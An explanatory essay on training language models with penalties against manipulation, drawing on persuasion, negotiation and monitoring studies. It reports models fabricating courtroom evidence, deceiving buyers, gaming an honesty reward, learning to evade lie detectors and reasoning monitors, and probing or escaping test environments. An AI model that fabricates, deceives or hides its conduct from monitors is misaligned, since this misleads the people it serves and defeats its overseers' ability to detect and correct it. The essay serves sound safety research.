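One objection to defender training is that a model has to understand a tactic to recognise it, and can use what it understands. *LieCraft* offers some support for this. Across its 12 models, those that were better at accusing saboteurs also tended to be more successful as saboteurs, and Olson and colleagues conclude that the two abilities develop together. But they compared finished models and did not train any, so the pattern may only show that more capable models are better at both. The Among Us results, in which detection did not improve as much as deception, also suggest that one skill can grow without the other.

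Training text already describes most of the tactics that a buyer would have to recognise, so a model trained as the buyer has few new ones to learn. Reinforcement learning also limits what it picks up, because training makes the buyer's own successful messages more likely, whereas it only reads the seller's lies. But the buyer writes out its reasoning, and a reward for correct verdicts would reinforce careful analysis of how a deception works. That could make the model a better liar if someone later asked it to lie.

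Knowing how to lie is different from being inclined to, and the experiments give good evidence that a model can have one without the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful saboteur in *LieCraft*, yet it chose sabotage least often. Olson and colleagues also tested open models whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. Two of the four model families then chose sabotage much more often, but the altered models were worse at achieving their aims. In Taylor and Bergen's game, adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" cut GPT-4 Turbo's deceptions from 23 in 144 games to none, without removing any of its knowledge. The same sentence cut Llama 3 70B's deceptions only from 71 to 58, so a reminder does not replace a settled inclination against lying.

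The objection matters more if the developer fears that criminals will ask the model to write scams, because even a small gain in skill then counts against defender training. It matters less if the fear is that the model will deceive its users unasked, since defender training never rewards deception and so adds little risk of this. Defender training also can't be relied on to make a model more honest, because researchers working on penalties have found that detecting fabrication did not reduce it.

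## How penalties are built and what they achieve

A developer that keeps contested tasks in training can change what the score counts. The general form is

reward = outcome − λ × (manipulation found).

The last term is the judge's finding, either a yes/no verdict or a count of the manipulative tactics it found. The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how many points each finding subtracts.

In the car example, hiding the faulty gearbox raises the chance of a sale from 40% to 70%, which adds 0.30 to the seller's expected reward. If the judge catches a hidden fault with probability d, the penalty lowers the expected reward for hiding by λd, so honesty has the higher expected reward only if λd is more than 0.30. With λ = 0.5 and d = 0.8, a seller that hides the fault averages 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, while one that admits it averages 0.40. If the judge caught only half of the hidden faults, hiding would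 average 0.45, and training would favour it despite the penalty.

### Setting the weight

A larger λ can make up for a judge that misses many cases. At λ = 1, hiding the fault stops being the better-rewarded strategy once the judge catches just over 3 cases in 10. But judges also penalize some honest pitches, and a larger λ increases those penalties too. If the judge wrongly penalizes a share f of honest pitches, honesty earns more only when λ(d − f) > 0.30. With λ = 0.5, d = 0.8 and f = 0.25, the honest seller averages 0.275 and the dishonest one 0.30, so the false alarms are enough to make hiding the fault the better-rewarded strategy again.

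Raising λ to 2 would put the honest seller ahead again, with a score of −0.10 against −0.90. But a seller that never makes a pitch scores 0, which is higher than both. A model trained with a heavy penalty and an inaccurate judge may therefore learn to stop making pitches.

Even a well-chosen penalty removes the last cases slowly. With a penalty, the push towards hiding the fault becomes p(1 − p) × (0.30 − λd) per attempt, where p is the share of attempts in which the model hides it. At λ = 0.5 and d = 0.8 the bracket is −0.10, so hiding becomes rarer. But the push against hiding weakens as p falls, because the training program can penalize only the lies the model tells during training. When the model hides the fault in 1 attempt in 100, the push is about a ninth as strong as at 1 in 10.

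### The Old Bailey experiment without a penalty

The most detailed test of such a penalty is the courtroom experiment that Wei and colleagues published in October 2026. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as prosecutors in 1,121 of the Old Bailey trials and kept 100 trials for testing. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played either a neutral juror, who started with a 50% probability of guilt, or a stubborn one, who started with 10%.

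The prosecutor was instructed to be honest about what it presented. The juror couldn't see the evidence file and was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. This made invented evidence unusually effective, so the experiment probably overstates how much a model would gain by fabricating evidence in front of a suspicious audience.

The researchers first trained the models for 100 steps with no penalty. Against the stubborn juror, Qwen3-4B's average shift in the probability of conviction rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and Qwen3-8B's from 0.37 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.90. The average number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, and fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end of training, Qwen3-4B invented evidence in nearly every game if it had trained against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games if it had trained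 against the neutral one.

One of the trials concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45. The trained Qwen3-4B wrote in its private reasoning that it needed something stronger. It then described to the juror a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from the public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the Old Bailey records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

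Both models also invented many more claims than before in two persuasion tasks that were not part of the training, House Showing and a task where a nutritionist advises a patient. Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 courtroom transcripts to find out which strategies the reward had favoured, allowing for differences between cases, models and prompts. Inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and dictating the juror's belief were among the strategies most closely associated with a high final probability of conviction. Some acceptable strategies, including logical argument, were also associated with a high probability. Because the reward favoured both kinds, training could strengthen whichever the model found first.

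### Why instructions wore off

Before trying penalties, the researchers gave the prosecutor model definitions of all 42 strategies and told it not to use the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, these instructions reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Giving the models examples helped more. The researchers trained them to imitate 614 transcripts in which the judge had found nothing misaligned. The reductions were 45.1% and 16.4% when OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had written the transcripts, and 19.2% and 27.2% when the models imitated their own.

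Most of this improvement disappeared once the models trained on the outcome-only reward, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved. In one trial, Qwen3-4B listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and promised to make no false claims. It then cited a letter, claiming that it was dated 1 November 1849 and that someone had checked it against estate records. The evidence gave no date for the letter and didn't mention such a check.

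Instructions and examples change what a model tries at first, but the reward still reinforced every invention that worked. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a similar loss in haggling over a single item. A model had learned by imitation to be selective about which deals to accept, and reinforcement learning made it less selective. The reward was zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a deal worse than none, so it gave the model no incentive to tell them apart. The paper recommends an explicit penalty for the bad deals.

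### What the penalty achieved

Wei and colleagues then kept the instructions and changed the reward to

final probability − starting probability + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies.

If a prosecutor raises the stubborn juror's probability of conviction from 0.10 to 0.96 by inventing one document and misrepresenting a witness, it has used two misaligned strategies, so its reward is 0.86 − 0.60 = 0.26, before the bonus for correct formatting. A prosecutor that raises the probability only to 0.60, using the real evidence, gets a reward of 0.50. A misaligned strategy that the judge is certain to catch increases the reward only if it adds more than 30 percentage points to the probability of conviction.

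The table shows the results after 200 steps of training. The gain is the increase in how far the prosecutor moved the stubborn juror.

| Preparation before penalty training | Model | Fall in misaligned strategies | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| Instructions only | Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 31.0% |
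| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 48.5% |

The models became both more persuasive and less manipulative, which outcome-only training had not achieved. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, showed a similar pattern. The improvement also appeared in House Showing and the nutrition task, where the models had never trained with a penalty.

Penalty training seems to work better when the model also learns from a stronger model's good examples. A penalty discourages bad tactics but doesn't teach the model good ones. Models that imitated their own clean transcripts gained little lasting advantage, perhaps because those transcripts contained no tactics that were new to them.

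Persuasion improved much less with the penalty than without it. Wei and colleagues don't state the baseline for their percentages. If it is the untrained models' shifts of 0.49 and 0.37, the models that had only instructions ended at about 0.62 and 0.47, compared with 0.86 for both after outcome-only training. Some of this loss is desirable, because when the evidence is weak, an honest prosecutor ought to persuade the juror less often than one that invents a confession.

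The researchers also published the bag trial as argued by a Qwen3-4B trained with both examples and penalties. The model relied on the real evidence, including the clothes a constable had found under a bed and the defendants' false statement that there was no other room. The juror moved to 0.35 after the first speech and 0.82 after the second. The prosecutor didn't mention in either speech that one defendant's wife had testified to carrying the bag into her own room, which suggests a more innocent explanation for how it got into the house. Leaving out evidence that favours the defendants isn't among the 11 strategies, so the model wasn't penalized for it.

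The list omits other tactics that many people would call manipulative. The instructions allowed 31 strategies, including time pressure, creating a sense of scarcity and appeals to guilt or fear. The 72.1% fall therefore applies only to the tactics on the researchers' list, and manipulation in the wider sense may have fallen by less.

### Why distortion was harder to reduce than coercion

Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as telling the juror that the probability of guilt is now over 90%. Distortive strategies, such as inventing or misrepresenting evidence, were harder to remove. Dictating the juror's belief, which is coercive, was also among the strategies most closely associated with success, so distortion can't have persisted simply because it works better.

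Part of the explanation may be how the penalty is calculated. Each kind of strategy that appears at all adds 0.3, so a prosecutor that invents six pieces of evidence gets the same penalty as one that invents a single date. To avoid the penalty, the model must give all three speeches without any invention that the judge notices. Dropping coercive language is easier, because a prosecutor can leave out a sentence such as "I urge you to update your belief" without losing any of its argument.

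The judge is also likely to miss more distortion, because it can recognise a threat or an order from the speech alone but has to check every claim against the evidence file to find an invented one. Wei and colleagues instructed it to count only specific new facts, such as a named person, a document or a date, to leave out any claim it was unsure about, and not to treat aggressive conclusions from real evidence as misrepresentation. These rules protect honest prosecutors from false alarms, but they also lower d for distortion and so reduce the expected penalty.

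A model may also make something up without realising it. The researchers showed the models claims that the models or their earlier versions had made up and asked whether each one was true. As outcome-only training went on, the models accepted more of these claims as true, and they did worse when asked during a trial than outside one. A penalty can still discourage such mistakes, but the model finds it harder to work out what it did wrong.

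Another possible remedy was therefore to train the prosecutor to recognise invented evidence. During outcome-only training, the researchers gave the models extra practice on 1,924 statements. A quarter were real evidence, a quarter were rewordings of it, and the rest were either earlier inventions or real evidence with one detail changed. The models became almost perfect at telling true statements from false, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

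The detection practice rewarded correct answers about evidence, while the main reward still favoured inventing evidence in court. Penalty training reduced manipulation without making the models much better at detecting fabrication. The models may have learned a cautious habit, such as staying close to the wording of the evidence, instead of checking each claim. The detection runs had no penalty, so they don't test whether better detection would help a model that also loses points for inventing things.

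### How far to trust the judge

In this experiment, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B played the juror, decided on the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies in the final results. Training therefore rewards the prosecutor both for manipulating less and for manipulating in ways that the model doesn't detect. The final count falls in either case, so the reported drops in manipulation may overstate the gain in honesty.

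Wei and colleagues had doctoral students in natural language processing review the judge's verdicts on 30 games, and the students agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81. For the six most common strategies, agreement was 91% and kappa was 0.78. Each game had 11 verdicts, so the students disagreed with about 16 of the 330, nearly all of them on those six strategies.

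The check provides real support, especially because some of the games came from models halfway through penalty training. If those models had already learned to fool the judge in many games, the students should have noticed. But the students saw no games from the end of penalty training, where the table's figures come from, or from models trained only on the outcome. They also saw the judge's answers before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement.

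The trade-off between persuasion and manipulation was similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another company, replaced the juror, so the prosecutors had not merely learned one juror's weaknesses. A stronger test of the penalty would be for people, or a judge not used in training, to count the tactics in the final models' games.

### A commercial price negotiator

Some of the reasons companies use penalties have little to do with manipulation. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that speaks with hotel managers to negotiate lower room prices for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform. Fliggy's stated rules for the model include no over-promising and no invented offers.

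Their method, called REPO, combines three sources of reward. A model trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies gives the main score. A judge then deducts points for breaking the rules of the conversation, and a program checks numbers, format and length. The total adjustment, E, can range from −100 to 100, and for a reply with a positive preference score the reward is

preference score × (1 + E/100).

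This scales the reward instead of subtracting a fixed amount. A reply with a preference score of 2 and a deduction of 20 points ends up with 1.6, which still beats a reply with no violation that scores 1.5. A 20-point violation therefore increases the final reward whenever it raises the preference score by more than a quarter. A developer who wants a firm rule would need larger deductions or a separate subtraction too large for a high preference score to offset.

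The published instructions tell the judge to deduct 20 points if the negotiator offers a service outside its job, such as contacting a colleague, and 30 if it treats a manager's silence as agreement. The second rule protects the hotel, but the judge also deducts 5 points if the negotiator fails to press a calm manager for a lower price, and 5 if it reveals internal terms such as "target". No published rule deducts points for a false claim, though the company removed confidential material before publishing and may have had such a rule. The negotiator's own instructions do forbid making things up.

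The training examples seem to contradict this. In one pair, the preferred reply says that nearby hotels are lowering their prices, while the rejected reply just repeats the request. Zhuang and colleagues also praise a trained model for its negotiating skill in telling the manager of an e-sports hotel that several competitors had already cut their prices. The published instructions give the negotiator only the target price and the current price. Unless the model had market data that the instructions leave out, it invented the competitors' price cuts.

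The method improved the conversations by the company's standards. Three human experts rated 30 real conversations, and the average rose from 3.43 out of 5 for the original model to 4.63. On 45 difficult conversations where an earlier model had made mistakes, the new one fixed 93% of the problems, and fixed 76% without introducing another. None of these evaluations tested whether what the model told the hotel was true. REPO shows that penalties can work within a commercial negotiator, but provides no evidence that they made this one less manipulative.

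### Counting the other party's gains

Instead of looking for manipulation, a developer could change the reward so that manipulation has less to offer. The seller's reward might include some of what the buyer gains or loses:

seller's gain + w × buyer's gain,

where w is the weight on the buyer. Suppose the car cost the seller $4,000 and is worth $4,700 to the buyer with its faulty gearbox. A seller that admits the fault sells it for $4,600, gaining $600 and leaving the buyer $100 better off. A seller that hides the fault gets $5,000, gaining $1,000 while the buyer loses $300.

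With w = 0.5, the honest sale scores 650 and the dishonest one 850, so lying still earns a higher score. With w = 1, both score 700, because the price only moves money from one party to the other. The seller then gains nothing by overcharging or by bargaining well, and bargaining is the skill the developer wanted to teach.

Equal weights don't remove every reason to lie either. Hiding the fault raises the chance of a sale from 40% to 70%, so lying earns an average reward of 490 and honesty 280. The buyer's loss doesn't change this, because the reward counts the two sides' total gain and the car is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. Such a reward discourages lies that produce wasteful deals, but it can encourage a model to trick people into deals that create value overall.

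The approach suits negotiations over several terms better, because the parties can do more than divide a fixed amount. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, a contract has between 7 and 10 terms that matter to the two sides to different degrees, so both can gain if each side concedes terms it cares less about. The program that scores the seller's result could also score the buyer's.

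A reward that counts both sides' gains could also catch harm that a judge looking only at wording would miss. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both buyer and seller, with each side seeking its own profit, the two sides together did worse than before training. The messages stayed bland, and the damage came from offers beyond what the other side could sensibly accept. A penalty for manipulative wording would have caught little, but a reward based on both sides' gains would have fallen. The researchers conclude that developers need careful reward design, external honesty constraints or explicit training against deception before they deploy such negotiators.

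### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A reward can also depend on whether the buyer ends up believing the truth. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of this called belief misalignment, along with the House Showing task that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. A model estimates what the buyer believes about each of the house's five features before and after the conversation. Belief misalignment is the change in the total distance between these beliefs and the truth, divided by the number of messages the seller sent.

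The researchers asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 conversations were. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.67 with the share of messages that a judge called deceptive. Sixty conversations are too few to establish which measure is better, but the result fits the idea that people care about being misled even when no single sentence is a lie.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on House Showing with several rewards. The table gives the main results. KTO trains a model on examples marked as good or bad, and PPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning.

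| Model or training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Meta's instruction-trained version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task reward and accurate beliefs | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| KTO, accurate beliefs only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| PPO, accurate beliefs only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues highlight the fall from 0.49 to 0.11, a reduction of 77.6%, and say it came without a significant sacrifice in performance. But the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, which seems significant. Training for honesty may not have caused that drop, because the model trained only for the task reward also scored 0.40. KTO didn't make the model better at selling even when that was the only aim, so the experiment can't show how much performance a capable seller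 would lose by being honest.

The best result also came from a run labelled as minimizing deception alone. The model got no reward for bringing the buyer to the showing, so it had nothing to gain by lying. The KTO run that combined both aims reached 0.29. As in the Old Bailey experiment, the models were trained and evaluated on the same measure. Training a model simply to imitate filtered conversations cut misalignment to 0.25 and left the task reward at 0.52, although the outcome-only training in the Old Bailey experiment suggests such gains could wear off later.

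If the seller still earns points for the sale, rewarding it for the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs works much like a penalty. Suppose the car buyer starts out 80% sure that the gearbox is sound. A seller that admits the fault removes an error of 0.8, while one that says nothing leaves it in place. If each unit of error removed is worth w points, honesty scores higher when 0.8w is more than 0.30, so w has to exceed 0.375. Unlike with an ordinary penalty, nobody has to decide whether silence is manipulation, because a seller that keeps quiet about the fault misses out on points whatever it says about the tyres.

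The measure also has gaps. If a buyer starts with no idea about any of the features, a seller can tell the truth about the garage and lie about the size of the house without changing the total error. Dividing by the number of messages also makes the penalty for a lie smaller in a longer conversation. And Abdulhai and colleagues point out that beliefs about different features can be connected. If a small house has many bedrooms, a seller who falsely calls it big may give the buyer a more accurate idea of the number of bedrooms, which may be what the buyer cares about most.

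A buyer with accurate beliefs can also still be pressured, for example by a seller that admits the fault and then asks for the signature eleven times. Wei and colleagues' penalty worked best on this kind of pressure and least well on distortion, so a developer might reduce manipulation more by penalizing pressure and rewarding accurate beliefs in the same task.

Such a reward needs known facts to compare the beliefs with. A program can check whether the simulated house has a garage, but nobody can be certain whether a defendant in 1849 was guilty. In negotiation, the developer must also decide which facts count. A buyer rewarded for giving the seller accurate beliefs about everything would reveal the most it could pay, as the untrained Amazon buyer did. The reward would have to cover beliefs about the gearbox but not about the buyer's budget. Choosing these facts still requires a judgement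 about fair dealing, but the developer can make it once for each task instead of having a judge make it for every message.

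## Whether penalties teach concealment

A manipulation penalty applies only to manipulation that the judge detects, so a model trained with one may either stop manipulating or continue in ways the judge misses.

### A subtler way to sell the car

A penalty can lead to concealment. Take the invented figures for the car with the slipping gearbox, where admitting the fault sells the car 40% of the time and lying outright sells it 70% of the time, but the judge catches 80% of the lies. Suppose the seller can also say nothing false and change the subject whenever the buyer comes close to asking about the gearbox. This sells the car 65% of the time, and the judge catches it only 20% of the time.

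At a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, honesty averages 0.40, the plain lie averages 0.30, and changing the subject averages 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55. The penalty has made the plain lie the worst of the three tactics, as the developer wanted, but the highest-scoring tactic, changing the subject, is still manipulative.

A larger λ can fix this if the judge makes few mistakes about honest sellers. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of honest pitches. Honesty then averages 0.40 − 0.10λ and changing the subject averages 0.65 − 0.20λ, so honesty scores higher only when λ is above 2.5. Above λ = 4, though, an honest seller loses points on average and would do better to make no pitch. The usable range is therefore 2.5 to 4. It narrows as the tactic gets harder to catch, and disappears once the judge catches only about 16% of cases. If the judge flags the subtle tactic no more often than honesty, no λ is large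 enough, because raising it lowers the honest seller's average score at least as much as the manipulative seller's.

Training may not quickly reach the tactic with the highest reward. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts the model is honest in 890, lies plainly in 100 and changes the subject in 10. With λ = 0.5 and no false alarms, the average reward is 0.39, slightly below the 0.40 for honesty. The first rounds of training therefore make both honesty and changing the subject more common, and honesty gains about five-sixths of the share of attempts that the plain lie loses. But once changing the subject is more than two-thirds as common as the plain lie, the average rises above 0.40 and honesty starts to become less common too. With the same judge and the same penalty, a short run could produce a more honest model, while a long run could produce one that almost always changes the subject. Wei and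 colleagues reported the effect of their courtroom penalty after 200 steps, so their result doesn't show what a much longer run would do.

Penalty training could greatly improve the judge's figures without reducing manipulation. If a model already lies plainly in every attempt, the judge flags 80 attempts in 100. If penalty training turns all of those lies into changes of subject, the judge flags 20. The developer sees a 75% fall in measured manipulation, but the model still misleads every buyer about the gearbox.

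As with plain lies, this can happen without the model wanting to deceive, but the model does have to try the subtle tactic occasionally. It therefore matters how wide a range of tactics the model tries, as well as how good the judge is.

### When training ended in honesty and when in evasion

Much of the worry that penalties teach concealment comes from *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, a study that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. They had a second model read the trained model's written reasoning and penalized reasoning that revealed a plan to hack the reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor, a result known as obfuscated reward hacking. The study's setting differs from a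 task such as selling a car, because the model was cheating on a task with no buyer to mislead, and the penalty applied to its reasoning.

Cundy and Gleave's own experiment comes closer, because it penalized a model for what it told a user. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened lately, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

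The researchers imagined a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer the deceptive answer because they don't notice the lie, and expensive ones notice it and prefer the truth. To save money, the company sends an answer to an expensive reviewer only if a lie detector flags it. The researchers built the detector by training a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, using 5% of the examples. In place of real reviewers, they used a formula that gave 2 points to a lie the detector missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie it caught. They then trained Llama on the resulting preferences.

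They compared two training methods. GRPO compares several of the model's own answers to each question, like the training in the car example. DPO uses pairs of existing answers, so it never scores the model's new attempts. The table shows three of the trained models, and its middle column gives the share of lies in the original examples that the detector caught.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
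|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of the model's answers once the detector caught less than roughly 70 to 75% of lies. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at the detection rates that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic.

In the second row of the table, the model ended up lying even though the point values favour honesty whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. If the detector had kept catching 57% of lies, a lie would have averaged 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 = 0.29 points, compared with 1 point for telling the truth. But the catch rate fell during training, and by the end almost all of the model's answers scored below the detector's threshold. A developer who measures a judge's accuracy before training and uses it in the formula for λ can therefore get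 the wrong answer, because training may change the lies until that measurement no longer applies.

A seemingly small increase in the detector's false alarms made a large difference. When it wrongly flagged 1 honest answer in 1,000, it caught about 68% of lies, and when it wrongly flagged 1 in 100, it caught about 91%. The first setting falls in the range where GRPO mostly produced models that lied, and the second in the range where it mostly didn't. Cundy and Gleave point out that companies have a financial reason to choose the first setting, because each false alarm means paying for a review.

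The results also depended on how strongly training limited the model's drift from a starting model. GRPO usually sets this limit by subtracting reward in proportion to how far the model's word choices have moved from the starting model's. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong limit brought deception close to zero, while with a weak limit about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. The limit works by keeping the model close to the starting model, which was already fairly honest.

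These results are encouraging for penalties in one respect, because training often ended in honesty even though the reward always favoured an undetected lie. But some of that honesty may have come from a weakness in the procedure. GRPO needs a score for every new answer, so Cundy and Gleave trained another model to predict what the reviewers would prefer. They suggest that when the detector caught 91% of lies, this predictor saw too few undetected ones to learn that they were rewarded. When they used a more powerful predictor with access to the true rewards, the trained models generally deceived more. They expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which would make evasion easier, though detectors that read internal activity also get better as models grow. They found no clear trend across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

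This experiment differs from a negotiation in several ways. The model gave a single answer, no counterpart pushed back, and the researchers assumed that lies would please people rather than letting the model discover this. They counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the background facts, so changing the subject wouldn't have counted. A model selling cars would have many more ways to mislead than this model did. It would also probably be trained with something closer to GRPO than DPO, as the grocery bargainers were.

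### Undoing learned concealment

If training can teach a model to conceal, more training might reverse this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first created a model that concealed its cheating. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming exercises while a monitor read its reasoning, and the model learned to pass the tests it could see. After training, it cheated in 86.3% of attempts, and the monitor recognised 1.4% of the cheating.

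Their remedy rewards reasoning that helps predict what the model then does. For each exercise, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by a program. The training software compares how likely each program is given its own reasoning with how likely it is on average across all the pieces of reasoning for that exercise. The reasoning earns a reward if the first probability is higher, so reasoning that could precede any program earns nothing. A second term limits how far the link between a given piece of reasoning and the program that follows can change, which discourages the model from inventing a private code. The method uses no monitor, so the model gets no practice at evading one.

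| Model | Cheating | Honest solutions | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative reasoning only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Out of 100 attempts, the original model cheated unnoticed about 85 times and the fully treated one about 17 times, mostly because it cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between a model that reveals what it was already doing and one that changes its reasoning and conduct, and their method doesn't favour either. The results also vary between runs, especially without the second term.

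The method might help a developer who suspects that a penalty has damaged a model's reasoning, but it wouldn't directly fix what a seller writes to buyers. A seller whose reasoning plainly states "keep away from the gearbox" is easier to monitor, but the buyer never sees that reasoning. The programming exercises also didn't involve deceiving anyone, so Anwar and colleagues did not test whether the result applies to sales.

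### The missing test in persuasion

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a penalty in persuasion training teaches concealment. The Old Bailey study comes closest, but it used the same model to set the penalties and to count the manipulation afterwards.

A direct test would need a second judge that played no part in the training, preferably people who know the facts of each case. Both judges would count manipulation before and after training. If it fell by 70% on the training judge's count but only 30% on the second judge's, the gap would measure concealment. The researchers would also have to count tactics outside the penalized list. The penalized prosecutor in the trial over the sailor's bag left out testimony that favoured the defendants, but Wei and colleagues did not report whether such omissions became more common during training. Measuring what the juror ends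 up believing, as Abdulhai and colleagues did for house buyers, would catch misleading omissions without anyone listing them first.

Two other cases hint that penalties could teach concealment. The hidden-role player that He and colleagues trained moved from flat lies to evasion, though no judge penalized its lies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company's Mythos Preview model kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. An answer buried in caveats isn't a concealed lie, but the model had learned to produce answers that the judge scored as honest.

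### Keeping the judge away from private reasoning

A plan to mislead someone is often easiest to find in a model's private reasoning. In the cologne negotiation, for example, the trained buyer's notes showed that it could pay more than it claimed. A judge that read those notes would catch the bluff. But if the buyer lost points each time it was caught, training would favour attempts whose notes didn't mention the budget, and the buyer could keep bluffing without leaving that evidence.

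A developer can avoid this by penalizing only what the model says to the other party, not its reasoning. A judge given the buyer's budget can recognise the bluff from the message alone. The developer can still read the reasoning to monitor the model, as long as what they find there doesn't affect the reward.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI recommends graders that penalize attempts to exploit the training environment but cannot see the model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI wrote the guidelines in response to incidents in which agents broke into computer systems. They don't address sales or persuasion, but the argument for hiding the model's reasoning from graders also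 applies to a grader that penalizes manipulation.

The separation is easy to break by accident. Anthropic found that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of its training runs to use the model's reasoning in scoring, and it froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, partly to fix this. Graders at OpenAI had also read reasoning in some of the training for recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Brief or partial exposure may therefore do little damage, but this doesn't show that penalizing reasoning on purpose is safe.

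Reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring even if no judge reads it. Anwar and colleagues trained another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to keep its reasoning short, and its average monitorability score on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

OpenAI's assessments of this risk have changed. Its paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not appear to do meaningful harm. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a study in which researchers told models to reason in a certain way, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models managed this less than 10% of the time, and one common kind of reinforcement learning made them much worse at it. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability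 across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning can increase this control. It also found that some changes make models better at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI expects future models to be harder to monitor. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, and being able to avoid a word on request is not the same as hiding a plan. But if a developer uses a penalty today and relies on the model's reasoning to reveal concealment, that reasoning may reveal less in later models.

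### Detecting without rewarding evasion

Anthropic's August statement describes another way to reduce the pressure. After its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, the company built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or tries to escape. It built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning, "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring". The statement doesn't explain the modification.

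A developer could instead stop a flagged attempt and discard it without subtracting points. In the car example, this would weaken the pressure towards concealment without removing it. Training would still use the attempts the judge missed, which include 80% of the changes of subject but only 20% of the plain lies. Since both tactics sell more often than honesty, training would strengthen both, but it would strengthen changing the subject about three times as fast as plain lying. Discarding attempts would also lose the penalty's main benefit, which is that it makes plain lies rarer.

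The pressure disappears completely only if the judge's verdicts don't affect which attempts train the model. The developer can still use them to find faulty tasks. Anthropic did this during its April freeze, when it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put them back only once it had fixed them. A developer could treat contested tasks the same way, keeping a negotiation in training as long as the model bargains fairly in it, and changing or dropping it if manipulation appears. That is closer to exclusion than to a penalty, although the developer decides task by task. It still favours tasks where the judge misses the manipulation, but selecting among a few hundred tasks is much less likely to exploit the judge's weaknesses than selecting among many thousands of messages.

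### Second judges, drift limits and audits

Cundy and Gleave recommend additional monitoring that isn't used in training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector that is. Their results suggest this can work. Many of the deceptive model's answers scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have produced more false alarms.

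A second judge from the same model family as the first may overlook the same things. A second judge can also lose its value through repeated use, even if the developer never trains against it. Suppose every training run produces a concealing model with a 5% chance of passing the second judge, and the developer retrains from scratch whenever a model fails. The chance that at least one of 20 models passes is 64%, and the developer would release that model. Keeping some judges for a single final check reduces this problem.

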